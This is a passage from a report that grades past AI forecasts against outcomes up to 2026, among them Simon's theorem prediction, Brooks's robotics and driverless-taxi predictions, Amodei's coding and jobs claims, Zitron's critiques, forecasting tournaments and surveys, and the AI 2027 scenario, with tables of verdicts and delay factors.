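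The British Academy for the Mathematical Sciences made a similar claim three weeks before the Riemann proof. According to a summary of its report, which Tao (2026) quoted on his blog in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, human expertise will "remain essential" for tasks such as choosing promising questions and providing key ideas. Alpöge's part in the proof fits that claim, but Claude's part and OpenAI's single prompts fit it badly. The summary doesn't specify which mathematics the claim covers, so neither case settles it. The claim drawn from Gödel's theorem in section 3 is just as hard to settle.

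### Simon's important theorem

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". If a theorem counts as important when able mathematicians have tried and failed to prove it, the program EQP proved one in October 1996. That was 38.9 years after the prediction, 3.9 times as long as Simon had expected. His chess prediction was off by about the same factor.

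If the theorem has to matter to mathematicians in general, which is closer to what most people would understand by "important", the Robbins result doesn't qualify and the prediction wasn't met until 2026. The delay factor is 6.9 whether the first qualifying theorem is the unit distance result in May or the Riemann hypothesis in November.

"Discover" might also mean that the machine must come up with the statement, not just the proof. Robbins and Riemann had stated their conjectures long before any machine proved them. Claude's result about prime numbers in August 2026 fits this reading better, because Anthropic had asked for something else and describes the result as an unintended by-product. This reading also gives 6.9. Simon's prediction came true on every reading, but even on the most generous one it was 29 years late.

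The Olympiad forecasts have Brier scores in the table because both men gave probabilities. Gelernter's delay factor runs to August 2026, the latest date his claim could have come true. Tao's guess of 2050 counts as "held" under the same rule as Coulom's forecast for Go, although it was more than twenty years too late.

| Claim | Date | Verdict | Delay factor | Style of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
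| Simon: a computer will prove an important new theorem within ten years (one on which mathematicians had failed) | 1957 | Came true late (1996) | 3.9 | Extension of early successes |
| Simon: the same (one that matters to mathematicians in general) | 1957 | Came true late (2026) | 6.9 | Extension of early successes |
| Gelernter: machines will prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years | 1960 | Came true late (2026 at the latest) | At most 22 | Extension of early successes |
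| Dreyfus: digital computers will have very limited success where no mechanical test shows what is provable | 1965 | Failed (2026 at the latest) | None | Impossibility argument |
| Yudkowsky: at least a 16% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2021 | Brier score 0.71 | None | Not stated |
| Christiano: at most an 8% chance of the same | 2021 | Brier score 0.85 | None | Study of past problems and medal thresholds |
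| Tao: mathematical research will always need people as well as AI | 2024 | Still open | None | Complementary strengths |
| Tao: an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | By 2026 | Held (2026) | Under 0.1 | Not stated |
| Academy for the Mathematical Sciences: human key ideas will remain essential | 2026 | Not checkable | None | Not stated |

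## Driverless cars, robots and AI at work

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis (section 7), but no robot could reliably carry a parcel from a van into an ordinary house. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described this pattern in 1988, observing that it is fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give one the sight and movement of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been evolving to see and move better for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without noticing the difficulty. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it. People who judge a task by how hard it feels will therefore often misjudge how hard it is for a machine.

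*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives current examples of what children and humanoid robots can do. A four-year-old can open a door with an unfamiliar handle and close it safely behind her. A nine-year-old could do most of a delivery driver's job, including climbing unfamiliar steps to a dark porch, if the parcels were light enough. Humanoid robots can dance and somersault, but only on hard floors and after practising those exact moves.

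Language models learned from a vast amount of text, but nobody has a comparable record of what people feel in their fingers when they pick things up. Brooks argues that current training methods also largely ignore force and inertia, which a robot must control to help someone out of bed. He sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he gains if customers doubt humanoid ones. But he also knows homes well, having co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

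### Brooks's dated predictions

In *My Dated Predictions*, Brooks (2018) predicted when dozens of events would happen in self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He published the list on 1 January and promised to grade it every New Year until 2050, when he will be 95. He gave some events a "no earlier than" date, some a "by" date and some both, and marked the rest "not in my lifetime".

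Brooks first asked how far each technology had already come. If nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off, and he was only a little more hopeful if there were prototypes. If companies already used something similar on a large scale, he thought it might come fairly soon, provided people wanted it. Driverless cars gave him good reason to be cautious. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour, but empty cars didn't appear on public roads for another thirty years. Brooks thought researchers had spent most of that time on the driving, and very little on picking people up or dealing with police and tow trucks.

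In July 2026 Brooks shortened his tables and judged seven forecasts with dates from 2026 to 2028 early, because he saw no chance that the events would happen in time. He is probably right, but the forecasts below remain undecided until their dates pass.

| Brooks's forecast | His date | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in ten major US cities | Not before 2025 | Five cities in 2025, 14 by September 2026 | Held |
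| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | 14 cities | Still open |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere in its area | Not before 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco since 2024 | Failed, though Brooks disagrees |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that takes a parcel from a van into a house | Not before 2025 | None | Held |
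| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by January | Held |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | A few demonstrations of single tasks | Still open |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Better suction grippers, slow progress on hands | Still open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | No agreed test | Not checkable |
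| Popular press starts running stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | He set no number of stories | Not checkable |
| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, which are deep learning | Still open |

The word "seems" makes Brooks's forecast about the dog hard to judge, and he didn't say who would decide whether it had come true. A reader of the 2018 post pointed out that the word lets developers take short cuts, and thought people could have a pet-like experience with a robot within five years.

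Brooks's forecast about press stories has a similar problem, because one pessimistic columnist might be enough to make it true. When a commenter called Yann objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, Brooks agreed. He had meant that the hype would burst and that something else would become the new "poster child" for AI.

He now counts large language models as that next big thing. They became famous in 2023, the earliest year he had allowed, and the key paper dated from 2017, which fits his remark that someone had already published the idea. He predicted well when the excitement would come, but counting this as a hit is generous, because he wrote "beyond deep learning" and he himself explains that language models are the same kind of network with many more layers.

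Brooks also wrote in 2018 that AI would consist of "point solutions", each good at one thing, for "a long, long time". Within about five years, a single language model could translate, write programs and answer exam questions. His forecast had no date, so it can't be proved wrong, but it was a poor guide to what happened. His doubts about robots have held up much better than his doubts about software, which fits Moravec's observation.

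Brooks says he has never altered the text of his forecasts, but the date in his first forecast about driverless taxis is "no earlier than 2022" in the original post and 2021 in the later tables. The discrepancy has not changed his verdict, because he thinks no truly driverless service had started by either date.

### Does a car with remote helpers count as driverless?

Waymo, Google's driverless car company, now runs a taxi service in San Francisco. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that it "looks and feels like" the kind of service he had not expected before 2032, but he doesn't count it because people help the cars. Remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, or to turn left when it keeps trying to turn right. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

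Two incidents support Brooks. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but at some of them the software sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up and waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks also describes walking towards an empty Waymo outside his house to stop it squeezing past a delivery truck with an overhanging load. The car made three attempts to pass before turning round, and he infers that a remote worker redirected it.

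Waymo told Congress that its remote staff advise the car but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car. Techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026) adds that the team does this by prompting the car to move at 2 miles an hour, whereas Tesla's staff sometimes drive cars remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

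Waymo uses few remote helpers. Its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports that about 70 were on duty at any time in February for 3,000 cars, which each week drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the helpers work in the Philippines.

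Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports figures from California's regulator showing 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles between July and September, or one every 206 miles. This suggests that the cars need help less often than "every few miles", which Brooks says people believe. A rough calculation also makes that belief seem unlikely. If every Waymo had needed help every three miles in February, each of the 70 helpers would have had to answer a request about every 32 seconds, day and night. At the California rate, it would have been about one every 36 minutes. However, the regulator's figure covers stops, so it may leave out help that a car receives while it keeps moving.

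Waymo's account still calls for caution. US senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff and criticised companies for refusing to say how often those staff step in. Markey's office (2026) reports that every company said its software would ignore dangerous advice, but that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

Brooks's own statements count against his ruling. In 2018 he noted that unoccupied Waymos had just appeared in Phoenix, and approvingly quoted a description of them as the first "driverless driverless cars". He recalls that a self-driving car originally meant one with no driver on board and no remote driver "offering control inputs". Waymo's cars fit that description if its staff only advise them. He also counts Waymo's service as driverless when he judges the forecast about 50 cities. By that definition, his San Francisco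 forecast was wrong by eight years.

His forecast specified "arbitrary pick and drop off locations", which gives him a better defence, because Waymo chooses where to collect him and rarely drops him right at his house. He also wrote that his milestones meant sustainable businesses, and Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider in the third quarter of 2026. A strict reader could call the forecast still open. "Failed" seems fairer, because members of the public can pay for a ride across a large city in a car with nobody at the wheel, and almost anyone in 2018 would have called that a driverless taxi.

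### From 14 cities to 50

Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected, but not fast enough to cast doubt on his 2028 date. In January 2026 he thought it had a good chance of going from five American cities to ten during the year. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) puts the total at 14 by September. To prove him wrong, Waymo would have to reach another 36 in the next sixteen months. The count depends partly on how a city is defined, because Waymo's San Francisco area also includes San Jose, but even a generous count is far short of 50.

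Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The cars drive about 50 million driverless miles every quarter (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*). In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles to its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

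Waymo's growth has been uneven. It took its cars off freeways in May after several safety incidents and began returning them at the end of July. In California it gave about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, and a record 357,000 a week in September. That was 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April.

### What the car industry promised

Brooks's caution looks better when compared with executives' forecasts from the same time. He keeps a list of 20 forecasts about driverless cars that leading executives made by 2017. Eighteen had deadlines by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those has come true, even late. The earliest deadlines passed in about 2018. A promise made in 2017 for 2018 has a delay factor of at least 8, and one for 2025 has a factor of at least 1. Brooks uses his strict definition here too, so a grader who accepts remote helpers might score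 some of the promises as "came true late".

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, was still setting very short deadlines in 2025. Tesla had about 30 robotaxis in Austin, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October Musk said the company would have 500 there by the end of the year. By November he talked of doubling the fleet, to about 60. He also wanted to start in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of the year, but Tesla had not started in any of them by then.

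Tesla had a service area of about 250 square miles in Houston by October 2026, according to Lambert. If Musk's target for Houston also dates from October 2025, its delay factor is about 5 at most. Even a factor of 5 is generous to Musk, because Brooks wrote in July 2026 that all of Tesla's taxis had a person in the front or a car following behind.

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) finds that recent misses are most common for cars, jobs, AI agents and human-level AI, and that forecasters usually got the direction right but set the deadline too early. Executives' promises about driverless cars fit this pattern, as Waymo's San Francisco service came about six years after their earliest deadlines, though eight years before Brooks's date. Keenable's list contains only misses, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.

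### Who writes the code?

Software can spread faster than cars because copying a program costs almost nothing. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. This was mainly a prediction about adoption, since AI might be able to write 90% of the world's code long before programmers use it to write that much.

The prediction failed for code in general. In October 2025, Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, from a website that grades AI forecasts, gave it two points out of ten. It reported that about 42% of code was "AI-assisted" in projects that used AI tools. That figure includes code that a person requested, edited and approved, and it leaves out projects with no AI tools, so AI must have written a smaller share of code across the whole industry. The website is a weak source for these numbers, but they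 would have to be very wrong for the forecast to have been right.

Amodei said his prediction had come true within Anthropic, and later that it was true of many teams there. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputed even this. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he may have been only a little early about Anthropic. But those companies employ a tiny share of the world's programmers, and their staff are unusually keen to use the tools they make.

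It is also unclear how to measure AI's share of programming. If AI writes nine throwaway scripts of 1,000 lines each and a person writes 1,000 lines of a bank's payment system, AI has written 90% of the code, but few people would say it has done 90% of the work.

### Ed Zitron and the dying companies

Ed Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, is one of the most widely quoted critics of the AI industry. In a November 2024 talk, he called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. He also named Google and Microsoft, and argued that they were pushing AI into everything out of desperation.

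In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu compared these claims with the companies' results. Profit here means operating profit, and the growth figures compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025.

| Company | Revenue in 2023 | Revenue in 2025 | Revenue growth, early 2026 | Profit growth, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% | 30% |
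| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% | 19% |

Zitron's word "dying" has no deadline, so he could still say that Meta will die later. His claim that the companies no longer knew how to grow was wrong. But the results don't prove that AI is paying for itself. Meta's profit grew much more slowly than its revenue in 2026, so its costs must have risen faster than its revenue.

Luu traces the error partly to Zitron's evidence. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimate that fewer people were using Facebook, when most other estimates showed use rising. Even a real fall in use would not have shown that the whole company was in trouble.

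Zitron was equally confident that Google's AI assistant, Gemini, would not reach 500 million users by the end of 2025. He called that forecast so unrealistic that Google should have fired its chief executive over it. Gemini reached 750 million. Luu points out that this complaint conflicts with Zitron's other one, that Google was putting AI into everything, because doing so could easily have raised Gemini's number of users.

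He also repeatedly said that the technology had stopped improving. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, simianwords, quotes him as writing in 2024 that he saw "no signs" that the transformer, the network design behind language models, could do significantly more than it already did. In December 2024 he said that AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 that models were "basically the same" as a year before. Between those two remarks, language models reached the gold medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

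One of Zitron's reasons was that models would keep making things up as often as they did in 2024. He treated a fault in the products of the day as a limit on what anyone could build with the technology. Luu had already noticed a way round this fault for programming. If software runs the model's code, reports the errors and prompts the model to try again until the code passes its tests, the user sees far fewer mistakes, even if the model makes as many as before.

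Luu, a hostile reviewer, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions and then read the posts it found. Luu warns that the review almost certainly contains errors, but corrects one popular accusation, that Zitron wrongly predicted OpenAI's collapse within two years. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gives him no credit for this, since almost any company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other.

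Zitron later wrote that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu finds that he made fewer dated predictions afterwards. Some of his financial warnings could still come true, but the failure of a large AI company would not make his claims about the models more accurate.

### What has happened to jobs

Amodei has also predicted that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Evidence from early 2026 showed nothing close to that. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) cites a survey from the US National Bureau of Economic Research in which 90% of senior executives said AI had not affected employment at their companies over the previous three years. American employers announced roughly 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and cited AI for about 55,000 of them, less than 5%.

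Even the 55,000 may be too high. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said some employers are "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause. None of the 160 companies that had filed, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, said yes, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026).

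This is weak evidence about the future and not very strong evidence about the present. A company may prefer not to tell a state government that it has replaced people with machines. The executives were looking back over three years, for most of which AI could do much less than it can now. Counts of layoffs also miss the people whom companies never hire. That matters a great deal for a prediction about entry-level jobs, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates can shrink its junior staff without laying anyone off.

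Amodei's prediction is still unresolved. Radiologists' experience (section 5) is a reason to doubt that good software must soon lead to fewer jobs, but many office jobs lack radiology's licensing rules and growing workload.

Some makers of humanoid robots expect even faster change in physical work. Brooks cites one chief executive who says the robots will be in 10% of American households by 2030. Brooks says no technology has ever spread that fast, and he has good reason for doubt, since even mobile phones took much longer after companies first had a working product. The first home robots will also rely on a person operating them remotely.

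The table leaves out Brooks's own forecasts, which appear above. He based most of them on how long earlier technologies took to spread. The delay factor for Amodei's coding forecast is calculated up to October 2025, the date of the figures on AI-assisted code.

| Claim | Date | Verdict | Delay factor | Style of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives: 18 promises about driverless cars, due by 2025 | By 2017 | Failed, on Brooks's strict definition | At least 1 to 8, depending on the deadline | Not stated |
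| Zitron: transformers show no signs of being able to do significantly more | 2024 | Failed (2025) | None | Argument from present failure |
| Zitron: Meta, Google and Microsoft no longer know how to grow | 2024 | Failed (2025) | None | Argument from selected signs of decline |
| Zitron: Gemini cannot realistically reach 500 million users by the end of 2025 | By 2025 | Failed (2025) | None | Not stated |
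| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code within six months | 2025 | Failed | At least 1.2 | Not stated |
| Amodei: AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | By 2026 | Still open | None | Not stated |
| Musk: Tesla robotaxis in Houston by the end of 2025 | 2025 | Came true late (2026) | At most about 5 | Not stated |
| Robot company's chief executive: humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030 | By 2026 | Still open | None | Not stated |

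## Forecasts with probabilities, 2022 to 2026

Sections 4 to 8 mostly cover well-known predictions, which are a biased sample (section 1). *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists the "loudest" predictions about AI. By September 2026 the site had settled five of them and marked only one correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four it marked wrong included Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Amodei's about code. Anyone who judged by that list would conclude that people usually expect too much of AI.

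Since 2022, several groups have reduced this bias by asking many people a fixed list of questions in advance and scoring the answers later. These forecasters underestimated AI progress more often than they overestimated it, especially in mathematics and company revenue.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people. Some were superforecasters, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The tournament ended about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

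By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
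| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. However, all four results depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

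Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram. They had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

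Experts expected faster progress on AI and climate than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Their better AI forecasts may be due as much to general optimism about technology as to special knowledge. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. Expertise and practice still helped, since a comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse than either group.

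### Accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe

The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would help show whose views on long-term danger to trust. But when it compared participants' short-term accuracy scores with the probabilities they had given for various catastrophes by 2100, the correlations were all close to zero.

This suggests that neither the superforecasters' failure on the Olympiad nor their success in earlier tournaments is good evidence about whether their views on extinction are right. But the test was weak, because many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and luck has a large effect on anyone's score over so few questions. That would tend to hide a correlation even if there was one.

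More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 replied. Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. As a group, they therefore expected much faster progress than the tournament's participants did.

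| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
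| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive because OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so many respondents could see that a rapid rise had begun. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench and underestimated it on OSWorld.

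The forecasters' largest error on a test was for Cybench. Judging from the few dozen explanations they left, Epoch AI suspects that many misjudged what models could do because they did not extend the existing trend. Others misjudged how companies would behave, expecting them to avoid reporting high scores because a model that did well would seem dangerously good at hacking.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its models. The median forecasts of a rise were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question.

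People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores than other respondents did, but they were no more accurate. So how well someone forecasts next year's scores is little help in deciding whether to believe their date for human-level AI. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still consider them a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI.

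### Forecasts made since 2025

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey about LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

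A reader pointed out that a score of 33% meant solving five of the 15 problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, so the new model added only two to the total. With so few problems, a modest improvement can raise the score a lot. Even so, the experts' expectation that reaching 33% would take five years is hard to defend.

The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026 when forecasting AI models' time horizons, as measured by the evaluator METR. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds about 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May,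 three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares many such forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, that experts did better but still underestimated it, and that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. He thinks readers should have expected anything a leader promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

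Todd has an interest in this conclusion, because in March 2025 he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and critics accused him of believing company hype. But he also reports his own bad forecasts. He joined the LEAP panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. AI passed that score in 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

He gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he treated it as more like going from 10% to 12%. Someone who makes this mistake sees almost no movement in the early years and is then surprised by a sudden leap.

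The largest errors were about mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium type in about 2054. AI solved one in 2026 (section 7), after less than two of the predicted thirty years, which gives a delay factor of about 0.06. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

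The LEAP panel did better, perhaps because its forecast covered a longer period. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast scores 0.16, although few of those experts can have expected it to happen within about a year. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to forecast the progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. According to Todd, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

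### Ten forecasts for 2026

Forecasts about everyday projects have held up better than forecasts about mathematics. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews, as of 13 August, ten forecasts that the blog's writer made in January 2026. For each of five kinds of task, the writer gave AI about an 80% chance of doing an easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one.

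| Kind of task | Easier task (80%) | Harder task (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2: not done |
| Organising events | Plan a child's birthday party: unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests: not done |
| Making videos | A coherent four-minute story: close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass as a festival entry: not done |
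| Designing games | A simple visual novel: probably done | An excellent text adventure or visual novel: not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal: arguably done |

The stated probabilities imply about five successes by the end of December, four of them on the easier tasks. By mid-August, AI had succeeded at three or four tasks, with more than a third of the forecast period left. This fits the writer's estimate that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, though ten forecasts are too few to measure the pace precisely.

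The writer admits to choosing tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Organising a wedding is probably the task closest to ordinary work, since a planner has to deal with caterers, guests and changes of plan for months, and the writer thought AI was still far from doing it.

### Revenue, public concern and deals

Even the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey expected only about half of the annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) that AI companies had reached by the end of 2025. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, so even with the correct starting figure they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion. Revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8.

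The same thing happened the next year. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion between them by the end of 2026, but the two had reached $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for all the leading AI companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

Sales have grown fast but have not yet had a large effect on total employment or economic output. Todd says most forecasters expected this, and the cautious view has so far been right on this point.

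Enthusiasts overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual figure. Some predicted more than 5% because they expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people. The question misses some concern, since a person can worry a lot about AI and still name inflation or immigration first.

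The State of AI Report has been less accurate at predicting business deals and government decisions than technology. It has graded 69 of its yearly forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In July 2026 it sorted the earlier ones by subject, counting a partial hit as half. The forecasts scored 75% on the AI industry's products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% on each of investment and geopolitics. The two lowest scores are based on four forecasts each, so one different result would have changed either score a lot.

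The forecasters gave no probabilities, so their overall record is hard to judge. Getting 48% right is excellent if each event had a one in ten chance, and poor if each was nearly certain. They say most of the events were unlikely. Their latest results were weaker, with two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

### Grading "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay "Situational Awareness" that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Jamie Harris graded the essay in March 2026 in *How did Leo do?* and called revenue its clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the best figure Harris could find was $60 billion.

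A reader objected that the forecast was within a factor of two and that the deadline was still months away, and Harris agreed that the mark seemed harsh. The reader had a point, because by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion, on Todd's figures. The forecast came true almost on time if it was about the industry. A forecast about one company would have been well short, since Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year in September.

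Another reader who kept a running scorecard marked three of the essay's predictions as on track, including growth in investment and in AI's abilities, and the prediction about AI researchers as unresolved. The reader counted one clear miss, Aschenbrenner's expectation that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fall far behind. The best were only about three to six months behind the leading companies' models.

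### How fast is AI moving compared with *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* is unusual among these forecasts because it mostly overestimated the pace of progress. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace (section 1). It averaged over categories, such as computing power and revenue, which gives between 58% and 66% depending on the type of average. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

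The difference arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected. If those seven were exactly on pace and the other eight, in three categories, progressed at 60% of the predicted rate, the average over predictions would be 79%, but the average over the four categories would be 70%. Averaging over categories gave the authors a lower score, but they reasonably chose it because they think computing power is a weaker measure of progress than AI's abilities.

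Individual grades can also change substantially. The original scenario included a graph of coding time horizons that contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted by the faster line on that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a corrected line.

Another category, which tracked how much AI speeds up software research, scored only 17%. One of the graders explained in a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts that the score was low mostly because they had revised the starting point. They now believed AI had helped researchers less in early 2025 than they had first thought, so by their new estimate the speedup at the end of 2025 was close to what the scenario had assumed at its start.

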